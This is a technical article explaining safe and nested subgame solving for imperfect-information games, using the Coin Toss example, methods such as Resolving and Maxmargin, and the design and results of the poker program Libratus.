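# Safe and nested subgame solving: the search method behind the poker AI Libratus

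## Why a position cannot be solved alone, and the methods tried before 2017

Subgame solving is a search technique for programs that play games with hidden information, such as poker. The program computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then works out a better one during play for the part of the game it has reached. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the technique into their poker program Libratus. In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals and became the first program to beat top humans at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Chess programs had searched during play for decades, but applying search to poker in the obvious way can leave a program with a worse strategy than the one it started with. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*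 (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus's search methods, which grew out of a few earlier attempts to avoid this problem.

### Hidden information and the size of poker

A chess program needs only the current position to search forward for the best move. It can ignore every other line the game might have taken. A poker player sees their own two cards but not the opponent's, so they cannot tell which of many possible situations they are in. In game theory, an information set contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart. A strategy gives a probability for every legal action at each information set. These probabilities matter because a player who always bluffs with weak hands, or never bluffs, is easy to beat.

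The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value, which is what that player earns on average when both play an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is the game's value minus what the strategy earns on average against the strongest possible opponent. Poker researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

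Most strong poker programs have approximated equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which the program plays simulated hands against itself. At a decision point, it compares what each action would have earned with the average earned by its current mix of actions. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. The next time it reaches that point, it plays the actions with higher regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium.

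CFR has to store numbers for every action at every information set, so the obstacle is the size of the game. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted 3.19 × 10^14 information sets in heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. Merging strategically identical card combinations reduces this to about 1.38 × 10^13, but Johanson estimated that standard CFR would still need 523 terabytes of memory. Researchers nevertheless essentially solved limit hold'em as a whole in 2015. No-limit hold'em has far more betting sequences, because a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars and the bets available later depend on what they have already put in. The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit even once.

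Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 states, far more than limit hold'em, yet researchers solved it in 2007. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) point out in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* that a program can split a game like checkers into parts, solve each part separately and join the answers.

Because they could not solve a position alone, poker researchers used an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that keeps as much of the strategy as possible. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), the *Science* paper on Libratus, gives two examples. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush are nearly the same hand, so the abstraction may treat them as one. A bet of $101 hardly differs from a bet of $100, so the abstraction may contain only multiples of $100. The program solves the abstraction and uses the solution, called the blueprint, to play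 the full game.

Opponents can make bets that the abstraction leaves out. When one of them bets $101, a program that relies on its blueprint treats the bet as $100 and looks up the reply. This is called action translation, and it can cause much larger errors. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a pot of 5,000 with 17,500 chips left to each player, and an abstraction that allows only bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000, and the program treats it as 5,000 and calls. The program then calculates that the pot holds 15,000 and each player has 12,500 left, when the pot actually holds 25,000 and each player has 7,500. A bluff that makes sense with the program's figures may be a mistake in the real game, because the opponent is getting much better odds to call.

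The same remedy might reduce both kinds of error. Far less of the game remains by the later betting rounds, so a program could solve the rest in fine detail, using the real pot and treating each hand separately. This remaining part is a subgame, which consists of everything that can follow from a publicly known point, such as a given series of bets and a given set of cards on the table. If a situation belongs to the subgame, so does every situation a player might confuse it with, so the subgame must include every combination of private cards the players might hold. Solving it correctly also requires knowing how likely each private hand is and what the opponent could have obtained by choosing actions that lead outside the subgame, and the subgame does not contain that information.

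### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm show the difficulty in a game small enough to work by hand. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 then either sells the coin or plays on. Selling earns Player 1 $0.50 if the coin landed Heads and costs Player 1 $0.50 if it landed Tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. Player 1 loses $1 if Player 2 guesses right, and wins $1 if Player 2 guesses wrong or forfeits. Forfeiting is clearly a mistake, but it will be useful to have one in the example. Player 2's result is always the reverse of Player 1's.

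Suppose Player 2 guesses Heads with probability *h*, guesses Tails with probability *t*, and forfeits the rest of the time. Playing a Heads coin then earns Player 1 an average of 1 − 2*h*, and playing a Tails coin earns 1 − 2*t*. Player 1 will sell or play each coin according to which pays more, so Player 1's best average winnings are

½ × max(0.50, 1 − 2*h*) + ½ × max(−0.50, 1 − 2*t*).

If Player 2 always guesses Heads, Player 1 sells every Heads coin for $0.50, plays every Tails coin for $1, and averages $0.75. If Player 2 always guesses Tails, Player 1 plays Heads for $1, sells Tails at a loss of $0.50, and averages $0.25. Player 2 does best by guessing Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. Playing Heads then earns $0.50 and playing Tails loses $0.50, the same as selling, so Player 1 averages $0. Player 2 cannot lower this average because Player 1 can sell every coin and break even on average.

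If the sale values are swapped, so that Player 1 gains $0.50 by selling Tails and loses $0.50 by selling Heads, Player 2 should guess Heads 75% of the time. The subgame where Player 2 guesses still has the same two coins, guesses and payoffs. The correct strategy there depends on prices in a branch that Player 1 has already declined to take, and a search starting from the guess does not include them. The poker equivalent of the sale price is what the opponent would have earned, with each possible hand, by folding or betting differently a round earlier.

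### Repairing a flawed blueprint

To compare the methods, Brown and Sandholm use a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. Player 1 plays three quarters of Heads coins and half of Tails coins. Player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Against this strategy, Player 1 earns $0 by playing a Heads coin and $0.50 by playing a Tails coin. Player 1's best reply is to sell every Heads coin and play every Tails coin, for an average of $0.50. The game is worth $0 with best play, so the blueprint's exploitability is also $0.50. The task is to improve what Player 2 does after Player 1 plays, without changing the rest of the strategy, including the sale values.

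The most intuitive approach is to assume that Player 1 has followed the blueprint so far. Of the coins that reach Player 2, a fraction ¾ ÷ (¾ + ½) are then Heads, or 60%. With those odds, guessing Heads earns Player 2 an average of $0.20 and guessing Tails loses $0.20, so the solution is to guess Heads every time. But Player 1 is under no obligation to follow the blueprint. By selling every Heads coin and playing only Tails, Player 1 can now average $0.75, half as much again as before the repair. This is unsafe subgame solving. (The word "safe" in this literature means that a new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one. It has nothing to do with AI safety.)

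Solving a subgame alone can produce a terrible strategy even when the blueprint is perfect. Ganzfried and Sandholm show this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 chooses first, in secret. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses each option a third of the time. If a solver holds that strategy fixed and works out Player 2's reply, every reply earns an average of zero. The solver may therefore return "always rock", which is optimal within the subgame but loses every time to an opponent who switches to paper.

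Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because Player 1 has no moves left inside the subgame. Ganzfried and Sandholm argue that the damage is smaller where an opponent can punish mistakes within the subgame, and a betting round in poker offers many chances to do so. They tried unsafe solving on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em against the two strongest programs from the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition. On hands that reached that round, their program's results improved by 87 ± 50 mbb/hand against one and 29 ± 25 mbb/hand against the other (95% margins). Neither opponent tried to exploit the weakness, so these results do not measure how exploitable the new strategy was.

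Resolving, a method from Burch and colleagues, drops the assumption about how the opponent played earlier. It adds a decision before the subgame. Chance first gives Player 1 a hand, with probabilities that leave out Player 1's own earlier choices, so in Coin Toss Heads and Tails are equally likely. Player 1 then either enters the subgame or takes an alternative payoff and stops. The alternative payoff for each hand is the most Player 1 could have earned with it in the subgame against Player 2's blueprint. In Coin Toss, this is $0 for Heads and $0.50 for Tails. A program solves this enlarged game and keeps only Player 2's part of the solution.

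"Always Heads" is no longer a solution, because Player 1 would take the $0 with a Heads coin and enter the subgame with a Tails coin, which would then earn $1 instead of $0.50. Player 1 can always secure the alternative payoff by taking it, and Player 2 can prevent Player 1 from earning more by playing the blueprint. In any exact solution, entering the subgame is therefore worth no more to Player 1 than the alternative payoff, whatever hand Player 1 has. The strategy outside the subgame is also unchanged. Working back from the subgame to the start of the game, Burch and colleagues prove that Player 1's best response cannot earn more against the resolved strategy than against the blueprint.

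The solver's strategy may be no better than the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the conditions require Player 2 to guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time, but allow any action in the remaining quarter. The blueprint meets these conditions even though it sometimes forfeits. Once Player 1 is willing to take the alternative payoff, forfeiting inside the subgame does not lower Player 2's payoff in the enlarged game, so the solver may leave the forfeits in.

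Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory, and for that it was enough to recover the old strategy. A program could store one value per opposing hand at the start of each subgame, delete the strategy for everything after it, and rebuild it when needed. They estimated that a related algorithm of theirs could solve limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, whereas the complete strategy would fill more than 200 terabytes, but the computing time required was still impractical. They tested the rebuilding on Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 936 information sets. Starting from a nearly exact equilibrium, Resolving brought exploitability as close to zero as computing time allowed, while an unsafe method levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand.

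They named improving a strategy as a second use, and tested it on a Leduc strategy built on a crude abstraction, in which a player holding a jack could not tell a queen on the table from a king. That strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. After 2,000 rounds of computation, Resolving had reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the unsafe method stayed at about 0.39. Resolving can therefore improve a strategy a good deal in practice, although improvement is not its objective.

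*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method called Maxmargin. A hand's margin is the amount by which the new subgame strategy leaves the opponent worse off with that hand than the blueprint did. Resolving requires only that no margin be negative, while Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss, if Player 2 guesses Heads with probability *h* and Tails with probability *t*, the margin is 2*h* − 1 for Heads and 2*t* − ½ for Tails. Forfeiting increases neither margin, so Player 2 always guesses, and *t* = 1 − *h*. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at *h* = 5/8 and *t* = 3/8, where both are $0.25.

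Player 1 still sells Heads for $0.50 but now earns only $0.25 by playing Tails, for an average of $0.375. This is $0.125 less than against the blueprint, which equals the Tails margin multiplied by the one-half chance of a Tails coin. Moravcik and colleagues prove more generally that if the opponent's best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls at least in proportion to the margin.

| Strategy for Player 2 after Player 1 plays | Guess Heads | Guess Tails | Forfeit | Player 1's best average |
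|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Resolving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | any remainder | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Optimum | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

Guessing Heads and Tails equally often is one of the solutions Resolving allows, and it limits Player 1 to $0.25, which is lower than Maxmargin achieves. Maxmargin uses extra guesses to defend against Heads coins that Player 1 would have sold anyway. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) showed that, with some blueprints, certain Resolving solutions are less exploitable than any Maxmargin solution. Researchers had for years considered Maxmargin strictly better. However, plain Resolving has no criterion for choosing the good solutions over the bad ones.

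Neither method can reach the optimum in this example. The optimal strategy lets Player 1 earn $0.50 by playing a Heads coin, but both methods limit that figure to the blueprint's $0. This limit is unnecessary because Player 1 could have earned $0.50 by selling. Player 1 therefore gives up $0.50 by playing a Heads coin against the blueprint, and the method in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper lets Player 2 make use of such "gifts".

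In the *Science* paper, Brown and Sandholm write that safe methods had been known for three years but went unused because they did significantly worse than unsafe solving in head-to-head play. Even in the small Leduc experiment, the unsafe method did about 0.004 chips per hand better than Resolving when each played against the original strategy. Brown and Sandholm partly blame the alternative payoffs, which the earlier methods set at upper bounds on what the opponent could earn. This secured the guarantee but tended to make the strategies too conservative.

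## What Brown and Sandholm added in 2017

Resolving and Maxmargin limit what the opponent can earn with each hand to what that hand could earn in the subgame against the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm kept the enlarged game that both methods solve but changed its alternative payoffs. They raised the payoff for hands that the opponent should never have brought into the subgame, and they replaced the cautious upper bounds with estimates. They then used the same enlarged game to compute replies to bets that the abstraction leaves out.

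### Gifts from the opponent

The worst starting hand in heads-up no-limit hold'em is a two and a seven of different suits. A player who holds it should fold at once, because every other action loses more on average. The earlier safe methods still guard against this hand in later subgames, even if that means playing worse against hands the opponent is likely to hold. Brown and Sandholm point out in the *Science* paper that this is unnecessary, because the program can let the opponent earn a little more with the hand in a subgame, as long as reaching the subgame with it remains a mistake.

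A gift is the difference in value between the best action available to the opponent with a given hand and the one they took. Reach subgame solving adds up the gifts the opponent made on the way to the subgame and raises that hand's alternative payoff by the total. The opponent in the enlarged game then has more reason to take the payoff, so the solver can concentrate on other hands. The change works with Resolving or Maxmargin. Reach-Maxmargin makes the smallest "reach margin" as large as possible:

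*R*(*I*) = *B*(*I*) − *N*(*I*) + Σ *g*(*I*′, *a*′).

Here *I* is a hand the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame. *B*(*I*) is the most the opponent can earn with that hand in the subgame against the blueprint, and *N*(*I*) is the most they can earn against the new strategy. The sum adds the gift *g* from every earlier decision *I*′ at which the opponent took an action *a*′ leading towards the subgame. Without the sum, the formula gives the ordinary margin.

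In Coin Toss, suppose that selling ends the game immediately. Playing a Heads coin against the blueprint is then a gift of $0.50, while playing a Tails coin gives nothing away. If Player 2 guesses Heads with probability *h* and Tails with probability *t*, the reach margins are 2*h* − ½ for Heads and 2*t* − ½ for Tails. The smaller one is largest when Player 2 guesses each side half the time. Player 1 then sells Heads for $0.50 and earns nothing by playing Tails, for an average of $0.25, compared with $0.375 under Maxmargin. Brown and Sandholm do not carry the example this far, but the figures follow from their definitions. (One passage of their paper gives the optimal guess as 75% Heads. This is a slip for 25%, since guessing Heads 75% of the time would let Player 1 average $0.50.)

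Reach-Maxmargin still misses the optimum of $0 because it uses some guesses to make playing a Heads coin worth less than selling it, even though this gains nothing. Combining gifts with Resolving instead allows any strategy that guesses each side at least a quarter of the time. That includes the optimum, but also guessing Heads 75% of the time, which is no better than the blueprint.

A program that re-solves more than one subgame must not count the same gift twice. Brown and Sandholm show this with a version of Coin Toss in which, after Player 1 plays, a public chance event sends both players to one of two identical guessing subgames. The blueprint guesses Heads and Tails equally often in both, so playing a Heads coin earns $0, which is again a gift of $0.50. If the program re-solves only one subgame, it can always guess Tails there. Playing a Heads coin then earns $1 in that subgame and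 $0 in the other, for an average of $0.50, and playing a Tails coin loses $0.50 on average. Both match the result of selling, so Player 1 can do no better than $0 overall.

In practice, the program re-solves whichever subgame it reaches, which has the same effect as re-solving both. If the program always guesses Tails in both, playing Heads earns $1. Player 1's best average is then $0.25, the same as against the blueprint, so the improvement is lost. The increases the program allows, each weighted by the chance of reaching that subgame, therefore cannot add up to more than the gift. Here it could allow an extra $0.50 in each subgame, or $1 in one and nothing in the other. Brown and Sandholm allow the same increase everywhere. This is safe, but it is wasteful when one deal of the cards leads to more than a thousand subgames, because the increase doesn't help in many of them.

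A gift can also shrink when the program re-solves another subgame. If selling the coin led to a subgame of its own, the program would re-solve that one too and might reduce the value of selling Heads from $0.50 to $0.25, which would make the original estimate of the gift too large. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on the gift in their theory and experiments, comparing the opponent's action only with alternatives that end the game at once, such as folding. Re-solving cannot change the payoffs of those alternatives. Larger gifts, up to the full difference measured against the blueprint, still leave the strategy no more exploitable than before, but the lower bound is needed to guarantee an improvement.

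Brown and Sandholm's Theorem 1 guarantees a minimum reduction in exploitability. Suppose the program applies Reach-Maxmargin to several separate subgames, and the opponent's best response to the resulting strategy sometimes enters one of them with hand *I*. Re-solving that subgame has then reduced exploitability by at least the reach margin *R*(*I*) times the probability that chance and the program's own play allow the opponent to get there with that hand. In Coin Toss, the best response plays when the coin lands Tails, where the reach margin is $0.50. Half of all coins land Tails, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least $0.25, and the actual reduction is exactly $0.25.

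The proof works backwards from the subgame. With any hand there, the opponent gains no more than the gifts made on the way to it. At the last decision where the opponent made a gift, the action they took was worse than the best alternative by at least that gift. Raising the action's value by the gift therefore makes it worth no more than the alternative was, so that gift drops out and only earlier ones remain. At the start of the game no gifts remain, so the opponent has gained nothing. Any positive margin on the best response's path carries back through the same steps as a loss to the opponent. Because gifts are never negative, the guaranteed reduction for a given subgame strategy is at least as large as in the corresponding theorem for Maxmargin.

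### Estimates in place of upper bounds

Gifts loosen the limits on some hands, but the limits are still based on what the opponent could earn against a flawed blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's second change was to consider what the opponent could earn with each hand if the program played the subgame as well as possible. To directly find the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames, the program would have to solve all the subgames together. But if it knew what the opponent could earn against that strategy with each hand, it could use those values as alternative payoffs, solve each subgame separately, and do just as well.

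In Coin Toss, the correct values are $0.50 for playing Heads and −$0.50 for playing Tails. To keep Player 1 from earning more, Player 2 must guess Heads at least 25% of the time and Tails at least 75%. The only strategy that meets both conditions is the optimal one. The blueprint's values of $0 and $0.50 would not have produced this strategy, so the method needs a better source of values than this blueprint.

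If every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, Maxmargin produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the least exploitable strategy. This is Theorem 2 of the NIPS paper and Theorem 1 of the *Science* paper. The bound is 2Δ because the opponent's value against the least exploitable strategy might exceed an estimate by Δ, so the solver may have to accept margins as low as −Δ, and the estimate may also be too high by Δ. Suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are $0.60 and −$0.60, each wrong by $0.10. Maxmargin then guesses Heads 20% of the time, and Player 1 can average $0.05, which is within the bound of $0.20.

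The program is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint. With estimates of −$1 for Heads and $1 for Tails, Maxmargin would always guess Heads and let Player 1 average $0.75, compared with $0.50 against the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm still call the method safe, but its safety depends on the estimates. They note that keeping the original Resolving limits as additional constraints would restore the strict guarantee. They report that Resolving does far better than Maxmargin with estimates in practice, although the theorem is about Maxmargin.

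The approach is useful because a poor strategy can still give a good estimate of a game's value. In a simplified two-round hold'em game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. The resulting strategies were weak. An ideal opponent could beat one of them by 112 mbb/hand. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/hand for Player 2's expected winnings under perfect play, close to the true figure of about 37. This is probably because the abstraction handicaps both players in similar ways, so their errors partly cancel. However, this comparison covers only the value of the whole game, while the theorem depends on the worst estimate for any single hand in any subgame, which could be much further off.

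Brown and Sandholm obtain the estimates by calculating the opponent's best response to the blueprint, with the opponent restricted to the same abstraction. The earlier methods let the opponent use the full game, where it could exploit every distinction the abstraction ignored. Later programs still use estimates. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, use them for both alternative payoffs and gifts in a program for a chess variant with hidden pieces. They found best-response values unreliable where the program's current strategy was still inaccurate.

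A solver can also rely too heavily on its estimates. Brown and Sandholm describe a subgame where two of the opponent's possible hands have estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy would limit these values to 0.99 and 9.99. Another would raise the first to 1.01 but lower the second to 0. The methods described so far choose the first strategy, because the second exceeds an estimate by 0.01. Unless the estimates are almost perfect, the second strategy is clearly better.

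Their remedy, distributional alternative payoffs, is to draw each hand's alternative payoff at random from a range around its estimate. The opponent sees the draw before choosing whether to enter the subgame, but the program does not. Exceeding an estimate by 0.01 then makes the opponent only slightly more likely to enter. If both payoffs in the example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the option to enter is worth about 0.39 to the opponent with either hand under the first strategy. Under the second, it is worth about 0.40 with one hand and almost nothing with the other, so the solver now chooses the second strategy. The random payoffs make the enlarged game infinite, but the solver does not have to represent every draw. At each step, it can have the opponent enter with each hand with the probability that a random payoff would fall below the subgame's current value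 for that hand. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm set the width of each range to the gap between a hand's value in the abstraction and its best-response value in the full game.

### Answering bets outside the abstraction

Suppose an abstraction contains bets of $100 and $200, and the opponent bets $150. Brown and Sandholm's program solves a new subgame in which the bet is $150, instead of treating it as one of the bets in the abstraction. They describe two versions of this method.

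In the "inexpensive" version, the subgame begins just after the bet. The alternative payoff for each hand is the most the opponent could have earned with it by choosing an action in the abstraction. The best action may be a $200 bet for one hand and a fold for another. The solver looks for replies that make betting $150 no better than that alternative, whatever the opponent holds. The program then adds the bet and its replies to the blueprint. If the opponent makes another off-tree bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process from the updated blueprint, so each new subgame is nested inside the previous one.

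This version has no strict safety guarantee, because the blueprint has no replies to a $150 bet that the new replies could improve on. Brown and Sandholm considered borrowing replies through action translation and calculating the opponent's best response to them, but rejected this because the calculation could be slow and translation is easy to exploit. They therefore have a 2Δ guarantee, which depends on how closely the value of the best action in the abstraction matches the value of the position under optimal play. They found that a small number of near-optimal bets was generally enough. An unusual bet that is worse than the best alternative also contains a gift, so the program can safely allow the higher payoff.

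Unsafe solving cannot use the "inexpensive" version, because it relies on how often the blueprint makes the observed bet with each hand, and the blueprint has no such figures for a bet it does not contain. In the "expensive" version, the solver goes back to the decision before the bet, adds the $150 bet to the options, and solves everything that follows. The solution includes how often the opponent should make the new bet with each hand. It also includes replies to every bet the opponent did not make, which takes extra computation. If the unexpected bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game again.

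Libratus used unsafe solving once, when it first reached the third of the four betting rounds, and estimate-based solving from then on. Brown and Sandholm explain that unsafe solving performs well in some situations and needs less information computed in advance.

Repeated solving can also accumulate errors, because each solution becomes the starting point for the next and the theorems assume exact solutions. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm used neural networks to apply Resolving throughout three small games. This greatly improved weak blueprints but seemed to make the strongest ones slightly more exploitable in two of the games. They suspect that incomplete solutions to early subgames and noise in the estimates caused this increase.

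### Choosing among equally good solutions

The enlarged game usually has infinitely many equilibria, so even an exact solver may have to choose among them. They are all worth the same within that game, but the January 2026 paper by Kubíček and colleagues shows that they can differ greatly in exploitability once the program uses them in the full game. As with the forfeits in Coin Toss, the solver loses nothing in the enlarged game by playing badly against hands with which the opponent takes the alternative payoff. In the full game, however, the opponent may well enter the subgame with those hands.

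Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent enter the subgame with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and find the equilibrium that results as this fraction shrinks towards zero. Playing badly against any hand now slightly lowers the player's expected winnings, so the solver avoids it. Game theorists have long used such "trembles" to rule out unreasonable equilibria, but usually at every decision in a game, which can make the computation numerically unstable. This method needs them only at the decision that Resolving or Maxmargin adds before the subgame. Kubíček and colleagues recommend making the trembles proportional to how often the opponent reaches the subgame with each hand under the blueprint. Unsafe solving also relies on these frequencies, but here they determine only the choices that the safety conditions leave open.

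They tested this on Leduc hold'em, the bidding card game Goofspiel, and Liar's dice, with 45 blueprints of varying quality for each game. The trembles did not increase exploitability, and sometimes reduced it by more than half. The benefit was larger for Resolving than for Maxmargin. With trembles based on the blueprint, Resolving did about as well as unsafe solving, without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. The main drawback was that the solver needed more rounds of computation to converge fully.

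The result still depends on the opponent's strategy in the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the blueprint has Player 1 play more Heads coins than Tails coins. Trembles in that proportion would lead Resolving to guess Heads 75% of the time, the most its limits allow. The forfeits would disappear, but Player 1 could still average $0.50. If Player 1 had played more Tails coins in the blueprint, the same procedure would have guessed each side equally often and halved that average to $0.25. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, November 2026) still describes the choice of which equilibrium to aim for as open.

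Sometimes the blueprint is the only strategy that meets the safety conditions. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. An opponent who has secretly chosen scissors loses every time, and any change to the blueprint would let them lose less often. "Always rock" is therefore the only solution under both Resolving and Maxmargin, although paper beats it every time. Counting gifts would fix this. Choosing scissors or rock against this blueprint is a mistake compared with choosing paper, and counting those mistakes in full as gifts raises all three alternative payoffs to the same level. Reach-Maxmargin would then play each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Kubíček and colleagues leave testing their trembles in combination with gifts to future work.

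## Libratus: the tests and the January 2017 match

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. Brown and Sandholm therefore compared their solving methods on smaller poker games, where a computer can find the strongest possible reply to any strategy. In the full game, they could only measure how much Libratus won from particular opponents, first an earlier program and then the four professionals.

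### Exploitability in smaller games

Brown and Sandholm tested the solving methods on three reduced versions of hold'em, each with only a few bet sizes. Two of the games, one small and one large, had two betting rounds, and the third had three. For each game, they computed blueprints from three abstractions of different coarseness. In the last round of the two-round games, a player can face 1,286,792 combinations of private and shared cards, which the abstractions sorted into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, called buckets. Each solving method then recomputed the last round without grouping any hands.

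The table shows how exploitable the resulting strategies are, in mbb/hand, with the finest abstraction of each game. For scale, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a rival program, notes that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/hand sizeable and that a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Method | Large two-round game, 30,000 buckets | Three-round game, 20,000 buckets |
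|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Resolving with estimates | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same, with random alternative payoffs | 10.5 | 74.4 |
| The same, with random payoffs and gifts | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did better than all three strictly safe methods with eight of the nine blueprints. In the three-round game, it removed more than three quarters of the blueprint's exploitability, while Reach-Maxmargin removed about a third. But in the large two-round game with 30,000 buckets, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. In the same game with only 2,000 buckets, where the blueprint was worse, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 165 mbb/hand to 38. Brown and Sandholm cite the failure with 30,000 buckets as an example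 of how variable the method is.

Estimates performed about as well as unsafe solving, or better, without a failure of this kind. They also improved on the blueprint in all nine cases. In the large two-round game, estimates alone did worse than the strictly safe methods, but also drawing the alternative payoffs at random cut exploitability by almost two thirds. Random payoffs helped with eight of the nine blueprints, and combining estimates, random payoffs and gifts beat unsafe solving with six of them.

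The *Science* paper's row for "safe subgame solving" lists 9.84 and 72.6 for these two games, which are the results of the estimate-based combination. Brown and Sandholm write there that safe solving reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game, but the best strictly safe method reduced it by a factor of only 2.2 in the large two-round game and 1.5 in the three-round game. For the small two-round game, the blueprint's exploitability is 91.3 mbb/hand in the *Science* paper but 9.13 in the long version of the NIPS paper, and the figures for unsafe solving also differ tenfold. The lower blueprint figure is more plausible, because the coarser abstraction with 2,000 buckets gave 37.4.

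Gifts made little difference when Brown and Sandholm divided them among subgames as the theory requires. Leaving them undivided removes the guarantee, but it reduced the exploitability of Reach-Maxmargin from 18.8 to 16.4 in the large two-round game and from 233.5 to 175.5 in the three-round game. In the two-round game, this meant multiplying the divided gifts by 1,755, the number of possible deals of the shared cards. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers asked whether leaving the gifts undivided ever did worse in practice (NeurIPS, 2017). It did not with any of the nine blueprints. In a separate test on two-round hold'em, however, exploitability was lowest when Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts by about 1,000, and multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than plain Maxmargin.

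Brown and Sandholm also tested bets outside the abstraction, in a two-round game with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the whole pot. They left the three-quarter bet out of the program's abstraction but let its opponent use it. With the leading form of action translation, which rounds a bet up or down at random, the program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, almost twice what it would lose by folding every hand. Nested solving with Reach-Maxmargin and estimates reduced this to 119 mbb/hand.

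The other versions of nested solving left exploitability between 122 and 150, and even unsafe solving reduced it to 148. Most of the improvement therefore came from computing a reply to the actual bet, whichever solving method the program used. The missing bet lay halfway between two bets in the abstraction, so the experiment did not test more extreme bets, such as several times the pot.

### How Libratus worked

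Libratus combined a blueprint, a solver that ran during play, and a module that repaired the blueprint overnight. The abstraction behind the blueprint had about 10^12 decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm's short paper *Libratus*. It kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds. In the third round it sorted 55 million hands into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. Most of its bet sizes were ones that earlier programs had often used, such as simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm solved this abstraction with a version of CFR that plays out randomly sampled hands. They made the algorithm about three times as fast by often skipping actions that had done very badly so far.

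During the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed the blueprint and rounded unexpected bets to a nearby size. The solver took over in the third round, and from then on Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth. The solver treated every hand separately and solved a new subgame each time the opponent bet. On each deal, it also raised or lowered all of Libratus's bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so the opponents had to keep adapting.

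Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the match result, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, describes the solver as ensuring that late changes would only improve the strategy. The theory does not support a claim this strong. Libratus used unsafe solving when it first reached the third round and estimate-based solving after that, and neither method guarantees an improvement.

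Each night, the repair module chose three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It chose three because the supercomputer could usually compute good replies to about that many in 24 hours. The module added the replies that were ready by morning. Libratus mostly used its opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, whereas earlier programs had typically learned from opponents to exploit their mistakes, which makes a program exploitable itself. However, Libratus computed some replies on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm considered this riskier, so it used those replies only against opponents who chose that size most of the time.

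The project used about 25 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Experiments and evaluation took about 13 million, the blueprint 6 million, and the solver and the repairs about 3 million each.

### Tests against an earlier program

The leading program before Libratus was Baby Tartanian8, also by Brown and Sandholm, which won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Libratus's blueprint alone scored −8 ± 15 mbb/hand against it (95% margins), so the two were about level. A standard adjustment that removes rarely used actions from the last two rounds raised the score to 18 ± 21. When the solver replaced that adjustment, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20.

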